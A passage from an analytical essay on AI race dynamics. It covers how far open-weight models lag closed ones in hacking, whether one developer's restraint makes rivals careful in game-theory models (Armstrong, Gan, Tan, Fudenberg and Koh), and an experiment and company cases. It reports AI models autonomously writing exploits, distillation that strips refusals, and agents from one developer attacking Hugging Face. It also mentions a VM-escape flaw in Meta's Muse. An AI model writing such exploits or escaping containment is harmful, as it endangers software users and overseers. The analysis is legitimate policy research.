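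It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's earlier average, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, which suggests that open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind. AISI found that the lag in hacking has shrunk; it was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The real lag may be longer than the table suggests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* argues that such benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results fit this. GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 points (75 to 87) on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, and by 19 points (42 to 61) on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch can't score a model that nobody outside the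 developer has tested.

The lag may also be shorter. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, whereas a serious attacker would. Those models were cheaper to run, too. An attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could partly make up for a model's lack of skill by trying more often.

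The lag between open and closed models is also not quite what premise 2 is about, because a less careful developer may keep its weights private. Meta, which has a D+ in the safety index, released its closed model Muse Spark in April 2026. It scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, close to the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months before. So the lag between closed developers can be very short. But the developer of a closed model can at least monitor users and cut them off, if it chooses to.

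### Copying the leader's answers

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and keeps the good answers, including worked solutions and records of how the model carried out long tasks. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. For the price of the queries, the follower gets results that the leader reached through expensive trial and error. The lag therefore depends more on how long it takes to collect the answers and train on them than on how long the original discovery took.

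A follower that trains on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation, can avoid copying the leader's safeguards by removing refusals from the data first. But it can't learn from answers the model never gave. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, its outputs contain few exploits to copy. This may be part of why Kimi K3 did much worse on ExploitBench than the leading US models, which could run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 cases, compared with none for K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, although K3 might simply have had less training in computer security.

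If distillation matters a lot, a careful developer that restricts access to a model protects it from attackers and also keeps followers from copying it, so they take longer to catch up. How much longer is hard to say. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on Z.ai's next model, says the simplest explanation is that the company is very good at what it does, having worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone. A follower like that would still catch up without a leader to copy, but more slowly.

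### What defenders can do with a lead

The careful developer's lead might protect people from other developers' models. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how, as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, more developers can reach a given capability, while the biggest spenders move on to capabilities that nobody has had before. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangers first, and they can warn others and help them prepare. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She would put effort into using that time well, because she doubts that anyone can permanently stop capabilities from spreading.

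AISI applies the idea to hacking, where defenders can use the time before others catch up to find and fix flaws. The leader's restraint matters because a model released to everyone on the first day helps attackers as soon as it helps defenders, unless its safeguards prevent misuse.

But defenders have to believe the warning and act on it. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said in June 2026 that the world was only months from AI models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. Axios added that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

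### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a test case for this argument. The model could find previously unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute says it found thousands of such flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 a run. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public.

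One of the partners was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. The model accounts for only part of the increase, because Mozilla had also become much better at steering such models and combining their results, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). No one knows how many of the 423 bugs an attacker would have found and used, but Mozilla fixed them before most attackers had anything comparable.

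Anthropic's lead over other closed developers was very short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic also held back only briefly. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public, but the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

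The lead over open-weight models lasted longer, but how much longer depends on what counts as catching up. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July. K3 had completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. If one completion counts as catching up, less than four months passed before anyone with enough hardware could run a model capable of the attack. But K3 averaged only 17 of the 32 steps, while the best US models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in.

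A success rate of one in ten matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network has no defenders, while a real one might have some who would notice the early failures.

Open-weight models had probably still not caught up with Mythos Preview on a broader measure of hacking ability when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier, or about the beginning of 2026. Z.ai's own figures are more favorable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench among the models Z.ai tested.

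All these dates assume that the restrictions worked, but there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. If any of those users had meant harm, they would have had the capability without waiting for a less careful developer to reproduce it.

#### When a fix helps the attacker

When a software developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches without help. It also used 21 patches for the core of Windows to build eight complete attacks, each of which gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine.

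Access to that model was restricted. By October, however, Epoch AI had done something similar with the open-weight GLM-5.3. The model took Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turned them into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Some of the 423 fixes may therefore have been dangerous for anyone who was slow to install them. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect these users, but that helps less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix.

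The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that frontier models can find and fix security flaws quickly enough, and that the hard part is getting the fixes onto people's machines.

### How long a lag would be useful

Suppose that attackers get a capability L months after defenders do. Defenders need f months to find the flaws and write the fixes, and after that the share of machines without the fixes halves every h months. When the attackers catch up, the share still exposed is:

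Share exposed = 2^(−(L − f)/h), if L is greater than f

The results below assume that f is two months. The values of h are illustrative. One month might suit a browser that updates itself, and six months might suit a hospital or factory that has to test every update and can't easily switch its machines off.

| Lag | Exposed if h is 1 month | Exposed if h is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 79% |
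| 7 months | 3% | 56% |
| 24 months | Close to 0% | 8% |

AISI estimates that the lag for hacking is between four and seven months. For software that updates itself, seven months is enough to protect nearly everyone from the flaws defenders have found, and the difference between four and seven months matters a great deal, so premise 2 could be false. For slow-moving institutions, premise 2 looks true, because more than half of their machines would still be exposed after seven months. They would need a lag of about two years, which is much longer than any estimate.

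Z.ai's precautions look small by comparison. The company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be long enough to warn a few software makers, but it is hardly long enough for hospitals to install fixes. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so defenders also benefit from less careful developers' models. But Axios also reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

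A lag of several months would give much less protection against biological weapons, because people can't be protected by an automatic update as software can. Even the fastest vaccines have taken most of a year to develop, and manufacturing enough doses takes longer. Stockpiling protective equipment or improving outbreak detection would take a country years. The lag for biology may also differ from the one for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its figures. If the biology lag is close to the general lag of four to eight months, less careful developers will have the capability long before the defences are ready. The interval would then be useful mainly for measures that governments can introduce quickly, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

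The argument fits loss of control least well, because until a leader learns to contain its agents, they are the most capable and so perhaps the most dangerous. The people at Hugging Face had no time to prepare, because the attack came from one of the leaders. A leader might use its extra months to learn how to contain its agents, and could then tell the others how to do it.

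## What one developer's restraint does to its rivals in formal models

Game theory is one way to test premise 3, that one developer's care does not make its rivals careful. The modeller writes down what each competitor wants, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor would gain by changing its own choice alone. The results depend heavily on the assumptions, and none of the models below measures the real risk from AI. They also leave out customers who prefer a safer product and rivals who copy a safeguard that works, so they can't show whether a race to the top exists. But they show how rivals that care only about winning and surviving would respond when one of them slows down.

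### When the leader refuses to cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest models of an AI race, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its performance is c − s. The developer with the best performance builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

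A developer that wins without a disaster gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. If another developer wins safely, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much each developer minds losing. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the developers know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second developer by Δ. If the leader picks safety level s, the second developer can overtake it only by picking a level below s − Δ.

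1. Overtaking gives the second developer a payoff of about s − Δ, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster once it has won.
2. Staying behind gives it (1 − e)s.
3. So it overtakes if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses the highest level that doesn't tempt the second developer to overtake:

s = min(1, Δ/e)

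Suppose three developers have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and e = 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it sets s = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. Its performance is then 0.8, which the second developer could match only by taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that insists on full safety, but their reasoning extends to that case. The leader's performance falls to 0, so it loses. The second developer's closest rival is now the third, which is 0.3 behind, so the second wins at s = 0.3 and the risk falls from 80% to 70%. But if the third developer had a capability of 0.75, the second would be only 0.05 ahead and would win at s = 0.05. The leader's insistence on full safety would then raise the risk from 80% to 95%.

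The table extends the example to smaller amounts of restraint, and to a race with only two developers.

| Safety level the leader insists on | Risk with a third developer at 0.5 | Risk with a third developer at 0.75 | Risk with no third developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no restraint) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| 1 | 70% | 95% | 20% |

A little restraint is worse than none in every column. At 0.3, the leader is still fast enough that the second developer has to cut its own safety to 0.1 or less to beat it. Full restraint helps most when there is no third developer, because the second then faces no other rival and can win at s = 0.8.

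The effect also depends on which developer holds back. If the second developer, rather than the leader, insists on full safety, the leader competes only with the third. With the third at 0.5, the leader races at s = 0.5 and the risk falls from 80% to 50%. With the third at 0.75, the risk still falls, to 75%. Restraint by the second developer never raises the risk in this model, because it can only lengthen the leader's lead over whoever is still racing. Restraint by a leader that is only slightly ahead may raise it.

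All this assumes that precautions set a developer back a lot compared with the differences in capability. In the example, full safety sets the leader back by five times its lead. If the capabilities were 10, 8 and 5 and full safety still set a developer back by 1, the leader could take every precaution and win anyway. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in general, the race is safer the more capability matters compared with risk-taking. They saw little that anyone could do to change this balance, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

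### One developer's restraint compared with a common rule

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's safety affects the danger. That assumption suits a race that ends with a single decisive system, but the incidents of 2026 involved more than one developer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets every developer's system add to the danger and compares what happens when one developer slows down and when all of them do.

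In his main case, three developers each have their own computing power, which doubles every six months. Each developer uses 5% of it for safety research and decides once, at the start, how much to use for making its models more capable. It uses the rest to serve customers. The race starts with the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with the first that surpasses human scientists in every field.

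A dangerous model carries some risk every month it is in use, and each increase in capability carries its own risk. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability with more knowledge, but it also spends more months there. A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the future value of all three.

Developers have two reasons to move fast. They discount future money by 3% a year, so they prefer to finish early. They also compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's eventual value, and a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning it against a given rival by 2.5.

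Gan took several of his inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that example, three companies going at full speed get through the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a government cap on each company's risk would cut the chance to about 40%. Gan calls these figures illustrative. He also assumed that developers at full speed put half of their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would settle on exactly that share. The 75% risk is therefore an input to the model rather than a prediction, and the results are about how the risk changes when developers slow down.

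#### Why each developer keeps racing

Gan works out how much danger a month's delay has to remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the disaster rate added up over time. A hazard of 0.12, for instance, means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. The smallest reduction that makes a month's delay worthwhile is:

Under a common rule: r

For a developer racing alone: Nr + κ(N − 1)w

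Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), w is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5), and κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning (0.075). With three developers, the second formula gives 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which is 33 times the 0.25% under a common rule.

The gap is so large because a developer that delays alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together, and it also falls behind in the contest, whereas nobody falls behind if all three delay.

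#### What happens when one developer slows down

The table shows Gan's results when one developer limits its research to a fixed share of its computing power and the other two choose their own shares in response. Without restraint, all three would devote 50% of their computing power to research, and total risk would be 75%.

| Careful developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Total risk if it acts alone | Total risk if all three do the same | Share of the common rule's reduction it achieves alone |
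|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The 0.06% in the first row is the share that would be best for the three developers jointly, without counting harm to anyone else. Even at this share, they would finish in 69 months, because computing power grows so fast in the model.

The rivals' response accounts for only a small part of the fall in total risk. On Gan's figures, if the careful developer went down to 0.06% and its rivals stayed at 50%, total risk would be about 61%. So about 14 percentage points of the 18-point fall come from the careful developer's own systems and about 4 from its rivals' slowing down.

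The careful developer would give up most of its chance of winning the prize for those 18 points. It would finish in 69 months, while its rivals would finish in about 20, so its chance would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred. Gan concludes that even a pledge by all three developers to go at the common pace wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

A fairly mild common rule would reduce risk more: the best rule that delays the finish by no more than 12 months would bring total risk down to 47%, compared with 57% when one developer almost stops.

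Rivals might not slow down when one developer shows restraint. In Gan's main case, a very small amount of restraint leaves their speed unchanged, because the prize is worth exactly three times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. They would slow down if the prize were worth more than that and speed up if it were worth less. The direction of their response therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

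#### How far to trust the figures

The 75% is a very pessimistic starting point. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives figures of 5 to 10%, though those aren't specifically about a race at full speed. He also ran the model with a starting risk of 25%, and a common rule lowered the total to 3.8%. He doesn't report what one developer could do alone in that case. But if one adopted the common pace and its rivals stayed at 50% research, total risk would fall to about 18.5%, which is about 31% of the reduction the common rule achieves. The same calculation gives 20% when the starting risk is 75%. One developer's care therefore achieves a larger share of the common rule's reduction when the starting risk is lower, because a catastrophe at a rival is less likely to make its efforts irrelevant.

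If the starting risk is below about 12%, Gan can't get a 50% research share in the model by adjusting the contest. Below that level, discounting and each developer's small influence over the total danger are enough to push developers past 50%, even if speed doesn't help them win anything.

Another limitation is that Gan's careful developer is careful only by slowing down. The computing power it frees goes to customers, and its safety research stays at 5%. A real developer might keep its speed and spend more on safety, but Gan tests this only for all three developers at once. If they all raise safety research to 25%, total risk falls to about 54%. Some of the benefit is lost because racing is more attractive when it is safer, so they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%.

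### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

The developers in Gan's model take some account of the danger, since a catastrophe would ruin them too. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared catastrophe may not slow a race at all, however terrible it would be.

He considers two sides that are close to deploying AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of thinking. The AI has a value V and costs I to build. It is safe with probability p, and if it isn't, each side loses D. Whoever comes second gets a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

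First to deploy: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Second: SpV − (1 − p)D

Both payoffs include the expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, so it doesn't affect which position is better. Suppose the second side gets nothing (S = 0), p = 0.5, V = 6, I = 1 and D = 10. The first to deploy expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the second expects −5. Deploying first has a negative expected payoff, but letting the other side deploy first is worse. If D doubles to 20, the payoffs become −8 and −10, and deploying first is still better by 2.

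Tan calls the range of values in which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, each side wants to deploy first once V is above 2, although deployment isn't worth the risk until V reaches 12. Raising D to 20 moves that second threshold to 22, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't stop the race unless it prompted governments to change the payoffs.

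The calculation compares going first with going second, but leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give both sides 0 and be better than either. Tan defends this by saying that he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to keep racing. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the think tank RAND, in which the two sides choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of going first.

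Tan's main model also assumes that the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a developer that is behind can overtake only by becoming less safe, so taking the lead adds to the danger. A worse disaster does deter developers in that model, because losing the race matters less by comparison, which lowers e. If e were 0.1 instead of 1, the leader in the earlier example would choose full safety and the second developer would let it win.

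#### The developer that believes it is safer

The catastrophe matters again in Tan's model if a developer thinks that its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. With S = 0, the advantage of going first becomes:

p(own) × V − I + D × (p(own) − p(rival))

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If D is 10 and a developer thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of building the AI, so the developer would want to go first even if the AI were almost worthless. A developer that fears a catastrophe more has a stronger incentive to race.

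The careful developer isn't necessarily wrong to act on the premium. If it is right about the two probabilities, and its rival would otherwise deploy, going first lowers the risk from 50% to 40%. The problem arises when each developer believes it is the safer one. Tan notes that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each defended taking part in the race on roughly these grounds, and they can't all be the safest. Hurrying also weakens a developer's claim to be safer, because p in the model rises with the time spent on safety research.

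#### When two developers pause without a contract

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for the possibility that both sides wait. Two developers choose how fast to advance at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each can see how far the other has got. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a steady speed g. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced developer is above the threshold, and it ends both developers' profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a developer's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

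A developer can either race at full speed whatever happens or pace. A pacing developer that is ahead and not too far above the threshold lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together no faster than safety does. The developers' behavior depends on λ, which measures how dangerous racing is.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), a lasting pause is impossible. The extra growth from going at full speed is worth more than the risk.
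- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each developer expects of the other.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. A leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

In one illustration, g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.9, so the limits are 0.5 and 1 and either outcome is possible. Two developers level at the threshold would each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. Both therefore prefer that they both pace, and they need no contract if each expects the other to respond to a breakaway by racing immediately. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of only 1.5% but still enough to deter it from slowing down.

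One developer's restraint can lead to a joint pause, but only if the rival was willing to pause too. The leader also has to give up its lead, because the follower races until it catches up. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader won't wait, since waiting would mean a long period of danger and lost growth.

The developers in this model respond to danger because pausing reduces it. The risk depends on the most advanced system, which stops improving when the leader pauses. In Tan's model, waiting achieves nothing because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway. Whether a real developer should expect its caution to reduce risk depends partly on how far ahead it is. If its rivals were only a few months behind, they would soon overtake it during a pause.

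Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If the disaster rate is the same at any height above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the illustration would lower the two limits to 0.2 and 0.4. A λ of 0.9 would then rule out permanent racing. This suggests that a developer could encourage restraint by sharing its safety research, although Fudenberg and Koh keep g fixed and don't model such sharing.

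### The assumptions behind the different answers

The table compares the four models. Each of them assumes that a catastrophe harms every developer, so they must disagree for other reasons.

| Source | What a loser keeps | Whether rivals can react during the race | Whether a worse catastrophe slows the race | What one developer's restraint does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner, depending on e | No | Yes, by lowering e | Raises or lowers the risk, depending on who is left |
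| Gan | A quarter of what the winner gets | No | Yes, partly | Lowers the risk, but much less than a common rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Continuing profits, reduced by the rival's progress | Yes | Yes, above a certain level | Can lead to a joint pause if the rival is willing |
| Tan | Nothing, in the main case | No | No | Nothing, because the rival deploys instead |

#### Winner-take-all prizes

Restraint looks least promising where the loser gets nothing, because a developer with nothing to lose isn't afraid of a catastrophe. Sharing the prize should therefore make developers more careful. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) tested this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding a pledge to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. All the developers promise to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which reduces e. If they pledge half and value the donations as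 much as their own profits, e falls from 1 to 0.5. The leader in the earlier example then races at s = 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the risk drops from 80% to 60%. The pledge helps less if the developers care less about the causes.

In Tan's example, the suicide region disappears if the second side gets about 45% of the value. When Gan makes the prize a lottery whose odds don't depend on speed, total risk falls from 75% to 12% without any rule. The share of that reduction credited to the prize depends on the order in which he changes the model, because the contest and each developer's small influence over the danger worsen each other's effects.

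Gan also finds that his three developers would slow to the common pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because nobody could get ahead by rushing. This seems to favour openness, though he points out that real releases come late and leave things out, and that foreign rivals can read them. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control over AI, so someone worried about misuse would also have to weigh the slower race against the help that published findings give attackers.

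#### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when developers know one another's capabilities, because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With two developers, e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% if everybody knows everyone's capability and 50% if nobody knows anyone's, including their own.

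Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion, that transparency can help sustain a joint pause. They assume that outsiders can't see a developer's new model until a fixed time after it exists. A developer that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival finds out. When the danger is moderate, a joint pause holds only if this delay is short enough. The time units in their analysis don't correspond to real months, so it doesn't show how short the delay must be in practice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could shorten the delay. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluator sees.

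The two results are compatible, because the developers in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't react to one another, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risks. When developers can react, seeing what a rival is doing also lets them punish it for breaking away, which discourages it from doing so. Tan expects that checks on what each side is developing would let the leader take its time early on, by proving that its rival is years from deploying. Near the end, proof that a rival is about to deploy might provoke the side that is behind into rushing out an unsafe system.

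#### The number of developers

Adding developers usually raises the risk in these models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, with everyone's capability known and the same settings as above, going from two developers to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%. This happens because the leader's nearest rival is usually closer when there are more developers. In Gan's model, total risk is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four.

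Fudenberg and Koh's joint pause involves only two developers, which is probably the easiest case. With nine companies like those in the *AI Safety Index*, each would have to watch eight others, and any one that preferred to race could spoil the pause for the rest.

Gan's figures also bear on whether a careful developer should join the race. He holds the danger at any given pace fixed as he adds developers, so the whole rise from 53% to 75% comes from everyone racing harder. This is a reason not to join if the newcomer would race like the others. If the newcomer stays far enough behind, its rivals have little reason to speed up, but it then has almost no chance of winning the prize that might have persuaded investors to fund it.

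## Evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful

The race models show what follows if developers want to win. Testing whether competition makes real people and companies less careful requires experiments and the record of what companies have done.

### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 of these participants. In each round, each player in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid slightly more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units,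 worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner could lose everything earned in the race, and choosing Unsafe more often made this more likely. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it in a third of the rounds had a third of that chance.

The table applies these rules to a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe. The figures are expected earnings in units.

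| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe in one round | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe, possibly because one Unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk even in the 90% group. If a rival always chooses Unsafe, staying Safe earns 5.4 units over nine rounds, while copying the rival has an expected value of 6.8 units even at the highest risk.

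Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was close to zero. Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group after seeing how the first players behaved.

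They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002) and less likely the further ahead they were (−0.296, p = 0.048). The coefficients are changes in the log odds of choosing Unsafe, and p is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, an opponent's Unsafe move corresponds to a rise to about 65%. Each extra step of lead corresponds to a fall from 50% to about 43%.

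The result about being ahead is fragile. It applies when both players have just chosen Safe, and it's no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

The result about opponents is more robust, but the estimate falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered analysis of attitudes to risk. That analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent response to opponents may come from reckless players happening to be paired together. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

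Even if the response is real, it only partly supports premise 3. If people copy an opponent's Unsafe move, they are also more likely to choose Safe after the opponent chooses Safe, which is what supporters of a careful leader hope for.

The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing this would require a comparison group that developed the technology alone or split the prize equally regardless of speed. Fernández Domingos and Han do cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took a larger share.

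A setback in this race also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and a player who lost the race faced no setback at all. Neither would be true of an AI catastrophe. The players were not firms, and they had only a few pounds at stake and no investors, regulators or customers to answer to.

### When companies hurry

People who have left AI companies describe the same pressure. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) until he resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another safety researcher, who left OpenAI some months later, argued that even if one company wants to be responsible, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes all of them to go faster.

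Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities but didn't say which tests it skipped. Press reports are more specific. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week before the launch that May. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

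Safety documents have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and it had already tested the model for safety. If it had, the delay didn't make the model more dangerous, but outsiders had to rely on Google's statement until the card was published.

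The best documented case of 2026 concerns Muse, an assistant from Meta that can send emails and book trips for its users. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be sealed off from Meta's systems. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, which relays an investigation by 404 Media, reports that engineers found several flaws a few weeks before the launch in September. At least one could have let an ordinary user escape the virtual machine and reach confidential Meta databases. Security teams worked nights and weekends on fixes. A source at Meta said they had to fix the flaws without delaying the launch, and called the result hasty and insufficiently thought out.

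Meta did fix the flaws its engineers had found, and 404 Media notes that intense security work before a big launch is normal. At the launch, Meta's Vishal Shah told Reuters that nobody could guarantee nothing would ever go wrong, but that Meta had designed every part of the system to be as safe as it could. After the launch, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Meta employees reported that Muse had sent them bank balances and messages that seemed to belong to other people. Meta called these isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had made the details up.

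These cases show that companies sometimes limit the time for safety work to meet a launch date. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason, since a company without competitors would still want to please investors and have products ready for conferences. The cases are also a biased sample, because unhappy employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and newspapers rarely cover tests that took as long as planned.

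### When companies hold back

In 2026 OpenAI both stopped training and withheld a finished model while its rivals carried on, so competition does not always prevent a leading developer from holding back.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, although smaller-scale training continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". It gave no total, but estimated that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing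 power as the work it monitors.

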